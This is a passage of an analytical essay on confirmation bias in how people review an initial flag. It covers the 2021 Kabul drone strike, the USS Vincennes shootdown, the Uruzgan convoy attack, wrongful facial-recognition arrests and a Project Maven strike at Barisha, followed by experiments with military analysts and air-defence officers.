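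All this looks more like reinterpretation than underweighting, because the team saw the bag as a bomb rather than recognising it as innocent and giving that too little weight. It is harder to tell whether the team also underweighted evidence that it recognised as contrary. Some intelligence conflicted with the drone footage, but the public accounts don't explain what the team made of it.

### The fireball and the "righteous strike"

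The explosion was larger than a Hellfire missile should have caused. One service member told U.S. Central Command investigators that "the explosions were massive". In a statement on the day of the strike, Central Command said it was confident it had hit the right target. It cited "significant secondary explosions" as a sign that the car had held a substantial amount of explosive material, and said it had no indications of civilian casualties so far.

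On 1 September, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior US military officer, defended the strike. He said the secondary explosions made it reasonable to conclude that the car had contained explosives (reported by Good Morning America). He called it a "righteous strike".

The large fireball was some evidence that the car contained a bomb. How strong that evidence was depends on how often a missile causes such a fireball when there is no bomb, and a residential courtyard contains other things that can burn. Central Command later concluded that the most likely cause was gas from a propane tank just behind the car, although it couldn't rule out a small amount of explosive. According to Just Security, outside explosives specialists had told reporters within a couple of days of the strike that the blast pattern pointed to the missile alone. Nearby trees still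 had leaves, and the surrounding structures were intact.

The military also had early information about the victims. In 2023 Central Command released 66 partly redacted pages of its investigation after The New York Times requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Six of the nine witnesses said they had learned soon after the strike that it might have killed civilians, and within three hours analysts believed that three children were dead (Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*). But these deaths didn't show that Ahmadi was innocent, so an officer could acknowledge them and still believe that the strike had stopped a bomber.

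McKenzie opened an investigation within 24 hours. On 10 September The New York Times published a reconstruction of Ahmadi's day and concluded that the dead were civilians (Human Rights Watch, 2021). A week later McKenzie called the strike a tragic mistake and said that Ahmadi probably had no connection with ISIS-K. He acknowledged that his investigators had used some of the newspaper's material. In The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*, Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, said that the military changed its account only because outsiders had investigated more thoroughly than it had.

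The delay is weaker evidence of lock-in than the eight hours before the strike. Officials who defend their institution in public may have private doubts, and these officials gave up the belief within three weeks. The same-day statement is stronger evidence than the delay, because officials treated the fireball as confirmation before anyone had examined the site.

### What the inspector general found

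The Secretary of Defense then asked Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, for an independent review. Said and his staff interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part directly. His report is secret, but a one-page summary, the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Said found no violation of law. He concluded that the people involved had sincerely believed there was a threat, mainly because of how they interpreted the intelligence and the car's movements.

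At his press conference on 3 November, Said explained that one could interpret the intelligence as pointing to this car, "but you can also interpret it as benign" (Stars and Stripes (2021)), which is close to a definition of neutral evidence. He also said that the team's conclusion had not been unreasonable. Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's organisation, asked how there could be a mistake if no one had acted wrongly.

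Part of the answer may be that small errors multiply, as they did with the café owner's cash deposits. An investigator who examined the team's interpretations one at a time might find none of them outrageous, even if together they made the team nearly certain.

The other failures in Said's summary are of a different kind. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, and nobody in the strike cell noticed. Said insisted that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have had to be looking for one. Just Security reports that he later told The New York Times that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before the launch. The Central Command pages mention trees and an overhang that limited the drones' view. A strong belief that the site was clear may have made people less likely to look for a child, but a poor view and two minutes' notice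 could explain the oversight without bias.

The communication breakdown also kept other evidence from the team, a problem that better reasoning by the team could not have fixed. CNN had reported that the CIA warned of civilians in the area. According to Just Security, CIA analysts had signs that children were present, but they did not sit with the strike cell, so the information arrived too late. The strike cell was in Qatar, while Major General Christopher Donahue, who according to Said gave the final approval, was in Kabul.

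Said found confirmation bias by questioning people about a decision that everyone already knew was wrong, and hindsight makes innocent explanations look more obvious than they were. He warns in his summary that what is clear now was less clear at the time. A stronger test would be to show the same footage to analysts who had never heard about a white Corolla and ask them what was in the containers. Nothing public suggests that anyone did this. The bag is still good evidence, because the investigators learned which earlier event had led the team to misread it.

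Said recommended procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias, wider sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how strike cells check for civilians. The procedures included a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Said left discipline to the chain of command, which had decided by December to hold nobody accountable. The DoD Office of Inspector General's separate *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is also secret.

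### Whether an AI system flagged the car

The public record does not show that an AI system flagged Ahmadi's car. McKenzie said the military selected the car "based on its movement" at a site it was already watching. He described the threat reports as mostly intercepted signals, with some information from human sources. On this evidence, the strike cell was not overseeing an AI system, but its task was much the same. Its members received a flag and then spent hours deciding whether it was right.

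Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (April 2026) suggests that AI may have been involved. It discusses Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that developed software to search surveillance video for, among other things, activity resembling people preparing car bombs. Such systems were in use in Afghanistan. The article compares the Kabul strike with an Israeli strike in November 2023 that killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters, also after people had loaded water into a car. According to the article, there is a "very real possibility" that algorithms matched both scenes to a car-bomb template and nominated the cars for attack.

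If the description of Maven is right, the military had software that could have flagged the loading of the trunk, but that doesn't show that anyone used it that day. The article concedes that it is impossible to know how the targets were selected. It also mentions Said's finding of confirmation bias and calls such bias a common problem with AI, but Said was describing how people had interpreted intelligence. The military picked out the car at 8:52, hours before anyone loaded the containers. Software that flagged the loading might have strengthened the suspicion in the afternoon, but it could have started the suspicion only by reacting to something earlier.

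The article proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose whether targeting algorithms played a part in any strike that harms civilians. That would settle the question for future strikes, but the answer for Kabul is probably in the classified reports, if it is written down anywhere.

### Whether the first compound was an ISIS-K site

The case against Ahmadi depended heavily on the first compound, so it matters whether the military had the right building. McKenzie said the compound was "very definitely" associated with ISIS-K and that militants had launched rockets at the airport from it less than a day later. But further into the same briefing, he said the rockets had come from "near" the compound and from other places near the car's route. Rockets launched from nearby are much weaker evidence about the compound itself.

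Said was less certain. According to Janes, a defence publisher, he told reporters that he had no reason to question the intelligence itself, but that the error was probably in its "correlation" with a specific house and a specific car. The New York Times later reported that the military still didn't know where the ISIS-K building was, as cited by Just Security. If the man who handed over the laptop bag was Ahmadi's boss, the visit also had an innocent explanation.

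The doubts about the compound are strong enough that it doesn't prove the original flag was sound. If the building was the wrong one, the first mistake was about an address, and eight hours of watching failed to correct it. Even if it was the right one, the team had to consider that people other than attackers might visit.

### Time pressure and confirmation bias

McKenzie stressed that this "was not a rushed strike", because the team had followed the car for eight hours and checked its observations against the available intelligence. A few minutes later he spoke of "extreme time pressure". *DoD Says Botched Afghanistan Airstrike in Final Days of War* (Beynon, 2021) reports that Said's investigators mostly blamed confirmation bias and a rushed timeline, along with scarce intelligence resources and a crowded city. Said called the result an "aggregate process breakdown".

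McKenzie's two remarks are compatible, because a team can watch a car for eight hours without learning who is driving it. He said the team had no opportunity to establish a "pattern of life", which means watching someone long enough to learn their routine. A week of footage might well have saved Ahmadi, because it would probably have shown him running similar errands on days when no attack was coming. Another eight hours of similar footage might only have given the team more bags and containers to misread. A telephone call to find out who occupied the second compound could have helped more than either.

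Some of the urgency also came from the team's belief that the car held a bomb. The threat to the airport was real, but a car parked three kilometres away was an emergency only if that belief was correct. The more firmly the team believed it, the less time it thought it had for checking.

Zenko thinks bias and time pressure worked together. In his account, the earlier attack and the warnings of another had primed everyone to look for a car bomb, and the short deadline then encouraged mental shortcuts. This seems the most plausible reading. Time pressure can explain why the team didn't investigate further, but not why the errors that investigators have described all made Ahmadi look more dangerous. If haste were the only cause, the team should sometimes have mistaken a suspicious object for a harmless one.

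The suspicion also determined where the drones looked. McKenzie said the military tracked many other people that day but nobody as closely as Ahmadi, because its resources were limited and this seemed a good lead. Said told reporters that US forces never tracked the Corolla that the intelligence had probably described. If that car existed, it could move about the city unobserved while the drones followed Ahmadi.

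### How far the case generalises

Said called the strike "very unique" and advised reporters not to draw conclusions about other drone strikes from it. The team had less time than usual and was acting in self-defence, under rules that required "reasonable certainty" about the target, whereas many other strikes required "near certainty".

Just Security replies that the methods were not unique, because the military used techniques for identifying targets that it had refined over many years. Zenko adds that investigators had made the same recommendations after earlier incidents. In the files on other strikes, Airwars found similar inferences drawn from ordinary behaviour.

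Neither side has the figures that would settle the matter. Ahmadi died in a capital city full of journalists, and security cameras had recorded much of his day. Most strikes in Afghanistan took place in rural areas that reporters and investigators could hardly reach, so a similar mistake there might never have been discovered. The Kabul strike shows that a trained team with excellent video can become confident of something false over eight hours, but not how often this happens.

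### What became of the recommendation on confirmation bias

In its 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, the Pentagon acknowledged that cognitive biases could contribute to mistakes about targets, and directed the armed services and defence intelligence organisations to review how they trained imagery analysts. The plan was part of a broader strategy that called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time mapping of where civilians were.

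The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep it. They write that the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since the programme ended, and that the reaction may lead to its partial restoration. Members of Congress have warned that the cuts may violate the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*).

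Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up work. The loss of records may matter especially for bias, because an analyst judging a carefully loaded trunk as evidence needs to know how often such trunks held explosives and how often they held something else.

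Some protection may survive in operational units. Said gave his full report to operational commanders so that they could correct their own procedures, and a strike cell can keep checking its reasoning without a programme in Washington. But the Washington programme has largely gone. When the multinational group on protecting civilians in war met at NATO headquarters in September 2026, the United States, which had co-founded the effort, sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

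## Other cases in which an early suspicion shaped later evidence

Investigators and reporters have documented other cases in which people acted on an early suspicion after seeing evidence that might have corrected it. The table compares four of them. The suspicion was false in three. In the fourth, the strike at Barisha, the US military has rejected the survivor's account.

| Case | The flag | Time before action | Evidence that people misread | What could have corrected it |
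|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A military transponder code wrongly matched to an airliner | Under seven minutes | A climb, reported as a descent | The altitude on the crew's own screens |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Headlights and intercepted radio talk | About three and a half hours of drone video | Prayer, unseen weapons, a turn away | Analysts' messages, or stopping the vehicles |
| Jacksonville Beach, 2023–24 | A facial-recognition match | At least eight months | A witness's choice of the same man's photo | Evidence that the culprit was a local regular |
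| Barisha, 2019 | A vehicle detected by Project Maven | Apparently very short | Unknown | Finding out who was in the vehicle |

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which is documented in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

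The airliner's transponder, which replies to radio queries with a code, sent only a civil code throughout the flight. But an operator on the ship also saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, and for almost 90 seconds his equipment stayed set to receive signals from near the airport while the aircraft flew away. The military code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. He announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large display. The tactical information coordinator, who relayed information about aircraft, queried the airliner again and got only the civil code, but he remained convinced that it was a fighter.

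Shortly before the captain decided to fire, the coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The ship's tapes show that it was climbing the whole time, from about 11,000 feet at a range of 15 nautical miles to nearly 13,000 feet at 10 nautical miles, when the ship fired its first missile.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that the coordinator had apparently distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario", which the inquiry called scenario fulfilment. This goes further than the reinterpretation in Kabul, where a bag really could have held a bomb. The coordinator reported that the altitude was falling when the data clearly showed it rising, rather than accepting the reading and explaining it away as a trick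 by the pilot.

Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator called out ranges which others mistook for altitudes, or swapped the two numbers himself. The figures fit this well, because at 12 nautical miles the aircraft was at 12,370 feet, so its range in miles nearly matched its altitude in thousands of feet. Anyone who then heard "eleven, ten, nine" as altitudes would have thought the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, gave that same figure for the reported descent. The first error may therefore have been a slip, although the crew's expectations could still explain why nobody caught it.

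The ship's senior air-defence adviser told Captain Rogers that the aircraft was descending without checking the read-out in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt his colleagues. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached that view independently.

The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had also heard the F-14 report. Two of them recalled identifying the aircraft as an airliner, and their captain judged it no threat, partly because it gave off no fighter radar signals. On Vincennes, Rogers had at first held his fire for the same reason. He later discounted the missing signals, reasoning that an F-14 can fly with its radar off. He also counted the unanswered radio warnings against the aircraft, though the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to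 monitor that channel. The comparison is limited because Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

Reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought that without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the altitude report alone probably didn't determine the decision. Crist thought the report might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. The term scenario fulfilment therefore implies a broader claim than the evidence supports. The crew's belief led them to accept a false report, but time pressure and the gunfight might have led to the same decision without it.

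If lock-in occurred here, it did not need a long review. General distrust of machines would not have helped either, because the computer showed the correct altitude. Even Crowe, in his first public account, said the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### The Uruzgan convoy

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), published by U.S. Forces Afghanistan, summarises the investigation led by Major General Timothy McHale. The military had recorded the drone crew's conversations, which show how its members interpreted the evidence at the time, whereas investigators in Kabul had to ask people afterwards.

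The suspicion began with a special forces team waiting for dawn to search the village of Khod. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the night from McHale's files in *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020). The team intercepted radio messages about Taliban fighters gathering and saw headlights flashing in the distance. When a gunship found vehicles there, the team's air controller, who relayed information between the ground commander and the aircraft, replied at once that "those vehicles are bad". The intercepts were a good reason to expect an attack, but nobody had linked them to these vehicles.

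A Predator drone crew in Nevada then followed the convoy. The third part of the essay, Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, quotes the crew's interpretations of the video. The camera operator took the passengers' stop for dawn prayers as a sign of the Taliban, although most Afghans pray at dawn. When the pilot saw no rifles, he said that the men hid them under their clothes. The camera operator had heard of an earlier strike where weapons turned up on men who had shown none for hours. At most, that might justify giving little weight to the absence of rifles. When analysts in Florida watching the same video reported a child helping to load a car, the pilot said, perhaps as a joke, that helping "means he's guilty".

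McHale found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, which is underweighting. The recordings contain examples of this, such as when the analysts reported two children and the pilot passed this on as two "possible" children. The crew also reinterpreted evidence within the same hour, as with the prayers and the hidden rifles.

The convoy's change of direction shows how little could have cleared it of suspicion. After two jets flew over, the vehicles turned west, away from the direct route to Khod. The controller thought they might be leaving or trying to outflank his team. The analysts wrote that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking, but the drone crew dismissed this and never told the controller. When an investigator later asked him whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, he answered that it could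 have "travelled north", back the way it came. A reviewer who can name a finding that would change her mind may therefore still not be open to correction, if she would accept no other evidence of innocence.

A colonel at Bagram who pressed for a strike believed the vehicles were approaching Khod. Their distance from US forces actually grew from about 5.5 kilometres when the gunship found them to 15 kilometres when the helicopters fired. The colonel told investigators that "in my head they have gotten closer" and admitted he had missed the direction indicator on the video.

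One person who joined late, a military lawyer in Kandahar, did read the evidence differently. He asked for the distance, learned that it was 12.8 kilometres, and said that nothing in the video showed hostile intent. He knew about the early suspicion from reading the earlier messages, but he was comparing the video with a written legal standard. His commander agreed to have the vehicles stopped and searched. The ground commander never heard of the plan and ordered the attack.

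Messages also lost caveats as they were relayed. The ground commander requested helicopters as a precaution, but their crews believed his troops were already under attack. Interpreting the video more accurately would not have corrected that mistake.

Bias was probably not the only cause. One analyst complained that the crew's desire to attack distorted its judgement, while the pilot said he had chosen the interpretation that was safest for the soldiers. Protecting soldiers can justify acting on a weaker suspicion but, as in Kabul, the danger to them was not evidence about who was in the vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that McHale credited the ground commander with patience but concluded that "the time bought by that patience was wasted". The helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured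 clothing, which suggested that women and children were present.

### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Software had compared surveillance photos of the culprit with a database and returned Dillon as a match with a similarity score of 93 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The score measures how alike two images are, but the chance that they show the same person also depends on how many other people look as much like the culprit.

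Dillon sued in June 2026, and most of the public detail comes from his side. The ACLU of Florida, which represents him, says in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* that police obtained the warrant using only the match and a restaurant employee's choice of Dillon's photo from a line-up. It calls the line-up unreliable.

Even a well-run line-up would have been weak corroboration, because the software picks the face most like the culprit's and the witness then tries to do the same. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 60 per cent of the time, and picks an innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time if police found him through, say, a phone record. Her choice then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If police instead found the innocent suspect because he resembles the culprit, she might pick him 40 per cent of the time. The ratio would then fall to 1.5, and an officer who still treated it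 as 6 would be counting the resemblance twice.

Better evidence was available. The ACLU of Florida alleges that police left two facts out of the warrant application: a search of licence-plate cameras had not found Dillon's car near the restaurant, and the culprit was a "regular" there. The plate search is only moderately useful, since Dillon could have travelled in another car, but he lived five hours away and so was unlikely to be a regular. If officers withheld these facts knowingly, they were building a one-sided case, which Nickerson distinguishes from unwitting bias, but the omission alone doesn't show whether they did.

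The error also went uncorrected for months. *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit* recounts that Dillon denied any involvement when an investigator telephoned him in December 2023, eight months before the arrest. Police may have accepted the match early and done little afterwards, rather than spending those months examining the evidence. That would be closer to automation bias than to lock-in from long review.

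The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which supplied the comparison, responded to the lawsuit by saying that a match alone cannot justify an arrest, and blamed the police who used it (Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*). But requiring further evidence gives little protection if police can meet the requirement with a line-up of lookalikes. They need evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, such as his location at the time of the crime.

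Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition have continued since Robert Williams sued the Detroit police over one in 2021, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, although supporters of the technology called his case an isolated mistake. Police jailed Randal Reid of Georgia for nearly a week after a false match, and a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay him $200,000 (Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*). These cases show that police have repeatedly relied on false matches. They are weaker evidence of confirmation lock-in, because officers can make this mistake without misreading later evidence.

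### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on a book by Katrina Manson, reports that Project Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and severely injured a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

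Barisha is the only military case here with a confirmed AI flag, but it doesn't appear to have involved hours of review in which someone could misread the men's behaviour. On the public evidence, the software found a vehicle but didn't judge it hostile. The commander, or someone advising him, must have made that judgement, perhaps because any vehicle near the raid seemed dangerous.

A few more minutes of observation might have helped at Barisha, although hours more of the same kind of observation did not help in Uruzgan. It is not known whether the commander had time to wait. The military rejected Barakat's claim and, as Shabibi reports, never released the results of a second review, so outsiders can't tell whether the commander trusted the software too readily or had other grounds for the attack.

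### What case reports can and cannot establish

Case reports can show that a suspicion sometimes shapes how trained people read later evidence, and how this happens. The Uruzgan recordings are the best evidence among these cases because they captured the crew's interpretations before anyone knew the outcome. The Vincennes tapes are nearly as valuable because they preserve what the crew could have seen, so investigators didn't have to rely on memories. Several sailors remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traced at least one of those memories to the airliner's fall after the missile hit it.

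Recordings don't remove hindsight altogether. An investigator who knows the passengers were civilians will notice the remark about prayer and may overlook an hour of careful observation. He may see bias in a guess he would have called good judgement if the convoy had been carrying fighters.

These reports cannot show how often lock-in happens, because investigators usually start with a bad outcome. The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from its air war in the Middle East. In one, forces in Ramadi saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which turned out to be a child. Every assessment began with a report that civilians had been harmed, so the archive would not include a crew that followed a car for four hours, decided it was harmless and let it go.

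Suppose two drone units have each made ten fatal errors after long reviews, one in 20 such reviews and the other in 2,000. Their error rates are 50 per cent and half of one per cent, but each unit's ten investigation files might look much the same. The files would also not show how many mistaken flags the long reviews had corrected. To find out, researchers would need a sample of reviews chosen without regard to how they ended, or an experiment in which they know the right answer and control what each reviewer sees.

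## Experiments with intelligence analysts and air-defence officers

An experimenter who writes the evidence knows how much of it supports each side, which an accident investigator rarely does. She can give analysts a balanced file and check whether they stay undecided, or give officers the same facts in two orders and check whether they reach the same verdict. Since around 1990, military researchers have run both kinds of experiment with people who make such judgements for a living.

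### Army analysts and a balanced file

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave pairs of US Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario. The analysts chose the most likely of three avenues of approach for the enemy's attack and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 reports and made a new estimate after each. In every round, three reports supported one of the two leading avenues, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

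The two sides were balanced, so analysts who judged the reports well should have ended about as confident as they began. But the analysts' confidence was high and tended to rise, whichever avenue they had picked. Pairs who disagreed at the start became surer of their different answers after reading the same 45 reports, which can't have justified both increases.

After the last round, the analysts rated how far each report supported or contradicted their hypothesis, on a scale from +2 to −2. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight than supporting ones. They often rated contrary reports as neutral and sometimes took them for enemy deception.

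Underweighting contrary reports could produce such a rise by itself, as it did with the café owner's mixed record. A pair who started 60 per cent sure of one of the two leading avenues and ignored the third would be 97 per cent sure after three rounds, given the same ratios and the same half weight for contrary reports.

Appeals to deception are harder to classify, because enemies do deceive. An analyst who expects an attack in the north may reasonably suspect that a column reported in the south is a feint. Even so, the report should usually count a little against her view, so if she dismisses it, she is probably underweighting it. If she treats it as proof that the enemy is hiding a northern attack, she is reinterpreting it.

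Tolcott later described the results in stronger terms, in an invited paper printed in Collyer (1992), *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium*. He wrote that the analysts seemed to have built a model of the enemy's plan and "distorted their assessment of new information" to fit it. The ratings mostly show underweighting rather than the reinterpretation his wording suggests, and they are better evidence than a short summary written afterwards. However, the analysts made the ratings only after the third round, when they may no longer have seen a report as they did when it arrived.

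The same paper describes follow-up experiments in which the bias was smaller after a brief orientation on biases in judgement, and when displays made clear how uncertain the positions of enemy units were. Analysts who could choose which items to get information about also paid more attention to contrary evidence than analysts who passively received reports.

That last result seems to conflict with *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, which found that people who chose what to look at were more likely to stick with a wrong choice. Both could be true, because someone who asks for a report has a question in mind and is more likely to notice the answer, even if most of her questions favour her own hypothesis.

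### The explosion on the USS Iowa

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tried to replicate the Army result and to separate reinterpretation from underweighting. The team worked at MITRE, a US research corporation, and included Lehner from the original study. Their 24 volunteers worked for a large research and development corporation, and half had been intelligence analysts, typically for nine or ten years.

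The volunteers investigated an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. Nobody has conclusively established its cause. The volunteers considered whether a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, friction had caused a spark of static electricity, or the gun captain had planted a small incendiary device. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the three explanations according to how likely each seemed. They also rated every item against every explanation, from −2 (strong evidence that the explanation is false) to +2 (strong evidence that it is true).

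To detect misreadings, the four researchers had first rated the items independently and dropped any whose direction they disagreed about. If a volunteer gave +1 to an item the researchers had rated −1, she had reinterpreted it by reversing its meaning. If she gave +2 to evidence for her favourite explanation but only +1 to equally strong evidence for a rival, she had read both correctly but weighed them unequally.

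The more points a volunteer had given an explanation, the more favourably she rated the next round's evidence for it. The combined correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But volunteers reversed the meaning of clearly diagnostic items in only 14 of 984 ratings. When Cheikes and colleagues looked only at the other ratings of diagnostic items, the correlation was 0.39. The bias was therefore almost entirely in how much weight volunteers gave the evidence.

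Of the 14 reversals, 11 turned contrary evidence into support, and nine of those 11 favoured, as one would expect, the explanation that the volunteer then thought most likely. The file held 11 items that contradicted one of the explanations, so the 24 volunteers made 264 ratings of contrary evidence. If about a third of those ratings concerned a volunteer's favourite explanation, volunteers misread roughly one in ten of the items that contradicted their favourite. In Rabin and Schrag's model, that rate is far below the one in three needed for lock-in when signals are right 75 per cent of the time, but it is about enough when they are right only 55 per cent of the time.

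Volunteers misread neutral items more often, in 247 of 3,336 ratings, and 144 of those misreadings treated the item as support. From the second round on, 69 per cent of misreadings about the favourite explanation were supportive, against 61 per cent for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Volunteers were somewhat too ready to see support in neutral evidence, but they did so for rival explanations too. In Kabul, by contrast, the strike cell's misreadings all made Ahmadi look more dangerous.

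Some of these "misreadings" may have been correct. Cheikes and colleagues treated an item that supported friction as neutral about ramming. But if only three explanations are possible, anything that makes friction more likely must make at least one of the others less likely, so a volunteer could reasonably have given such an item −1 for ramming.

The study is good evidence that people can give information too little weight without misreading it, but it probably understates how often they misread it in ordinary work. The researchers dropped items when they disagreed about which side the items supported, and those were the items most open to reinterpretation. Most of the remaining items were short paragraphs of text. A paragraph of expert testimony usually makes clear which side it supports, whereas drone footage of a man handing over a bag does not.

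The correlation might also partly reflect knowledge rather than bias. A volunteer who knew about naval guns could have had good reasons to suspect ramming and to take new evidence about it seriously. Darley and Gross avoided this problem by creating the initial beliefs themselves, but the volunteers in the Iowa study formed their own.

The study also offered weak evidence that volunteers stuck with their first choice. The researchers had arranged the file so that friction started behind and ended ahead, yet the volunteers on average still favoured ramming at the end. But friction's final lead was slight by the researchers' ratings. Subtracting the contrary evidence from the supporting evidence gives friction a score of 9, the planted device 7.75 and ramming 7.25, so a volunteer who finished undecided would not have been far wrong.

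Experience seemed to help. The correlation between belief and later ratings was 0.23 among the former and current analysts and 0.47 among the other volunteers. But experience may improve judgement only when people find out whether they were right. Tolcott's 1992 paper cites research on weather forecasters, which found that when they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rained very close to 70 per cent of the time. A forecaster finds out whether it rained by the next day, but a bank reviewer who freezes an account may never learn whether the owner was guilty.

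### Patriot and Navy officers

Air-defence officers work with fewer facts and much less time. The engineer Leonard Adelman and his colleagues studied whether the order of information affected the judgements of officers who operate the Patriot, a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. They had already examined this question in *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments* (1992).

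A later experiment used the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) reports that, under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order differed in how they identified aircraft and in whether they decided to engage them.

Experiments that vary the order of the facts can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Under Bayes' rule the order makes no difference, so if officers judge an aircraft friendly after one order and hostile after the other, at least one of the verdicts is unjustified. This doesn't apply when the order itself carries information. An aircraft that leaves a safe corridor and then returns to it is behaving differently from one that follows the corridor and then leaves it, so an officer should judge them differently.

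Adelman and colleagues (1997), in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on Order Effects*, then looked at why the order of information mattered. They concluded that features of a situation can lead experienced officers to reason by building an explanation, and then to interpret the same item differently depending on what came before it. If officers could explain away the latest conflicting item, the early information dominated (a primacy effect). If they couldn't, the latest information dominated (a recency effect). Sometimes the order had no effect.

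Suppose an aircraft follows a corridor reserved for friendly traffic but doesn't answer a radio call. An officer who notices the corridor first may think the aircraft is friendly and blame the silence on a broken radio. If she notices the silence first, she may suspect an enemy and assume the pilot has discovered the corridor. In both cases, she keeps her first impression because she can explain away the second fact. But if she first thinks the aircraft is friendly and then sees it fire on a friendly base, she can't explain that away, and she changes her mind.

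The belief-adjustment model does not allow for such reinterpretation, since it treats each item of evidence as having a fixed meaning. The Patriot experiments found trained people reinterpreting evidence in their own field, which the Iowa study did not find.

Two-person teams also reinterpreted evidence. This is a reason for caution about the EU's rule that two people must verify a biometric match. If both people watch the same events in the same order, they may well reach the same explanation, and their agreement is then weak evidence that it is true.

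Tolcott writes that two incidents in the Persian Gulf helped prompt a US Navy research programme on decisions under stress. One was the Vincennes shootdown, and the other was an attack on USS Stark, which did not defend itself and suffered serious casualties. In 2001 Perrin and colleagues reported an experiment in which the order of information also affected the judgements of experienced Navy officers in a simulation of a ship's defences. They acknowledged, however, that the officers might have been matching what they saw to familiar patterns.

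### Why the analysts and officers responded differently

The Army analysts and the Iowa volunteers let their early beliefs dominate, while the officers did so only when they could explain later information away. Cheikes and colleagues suggest that the number of items of evidence accounts for much of the difference. Hogarth and Einhorn's experiments, which found a recency effect, varied two critical pieces of evidence, and the 1997 Patriot task had only five items. The analysts had 45 items and the Iowa volunteers had 60. With so many items, a single late report can't dominate, and a small bias in each rating can accumulate over more ratings.

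Ambiguity may matter even more, because ambiguous evidence is easier to explain away. The Army analysts could dismiss almost any contrary report as an enemy trick, but an officer who sees an aircraft open fire has fewer ways to discount it. The number of items can't be the whole explanation, since the Patriot officers showed primacy or recency in the same kind of short task.

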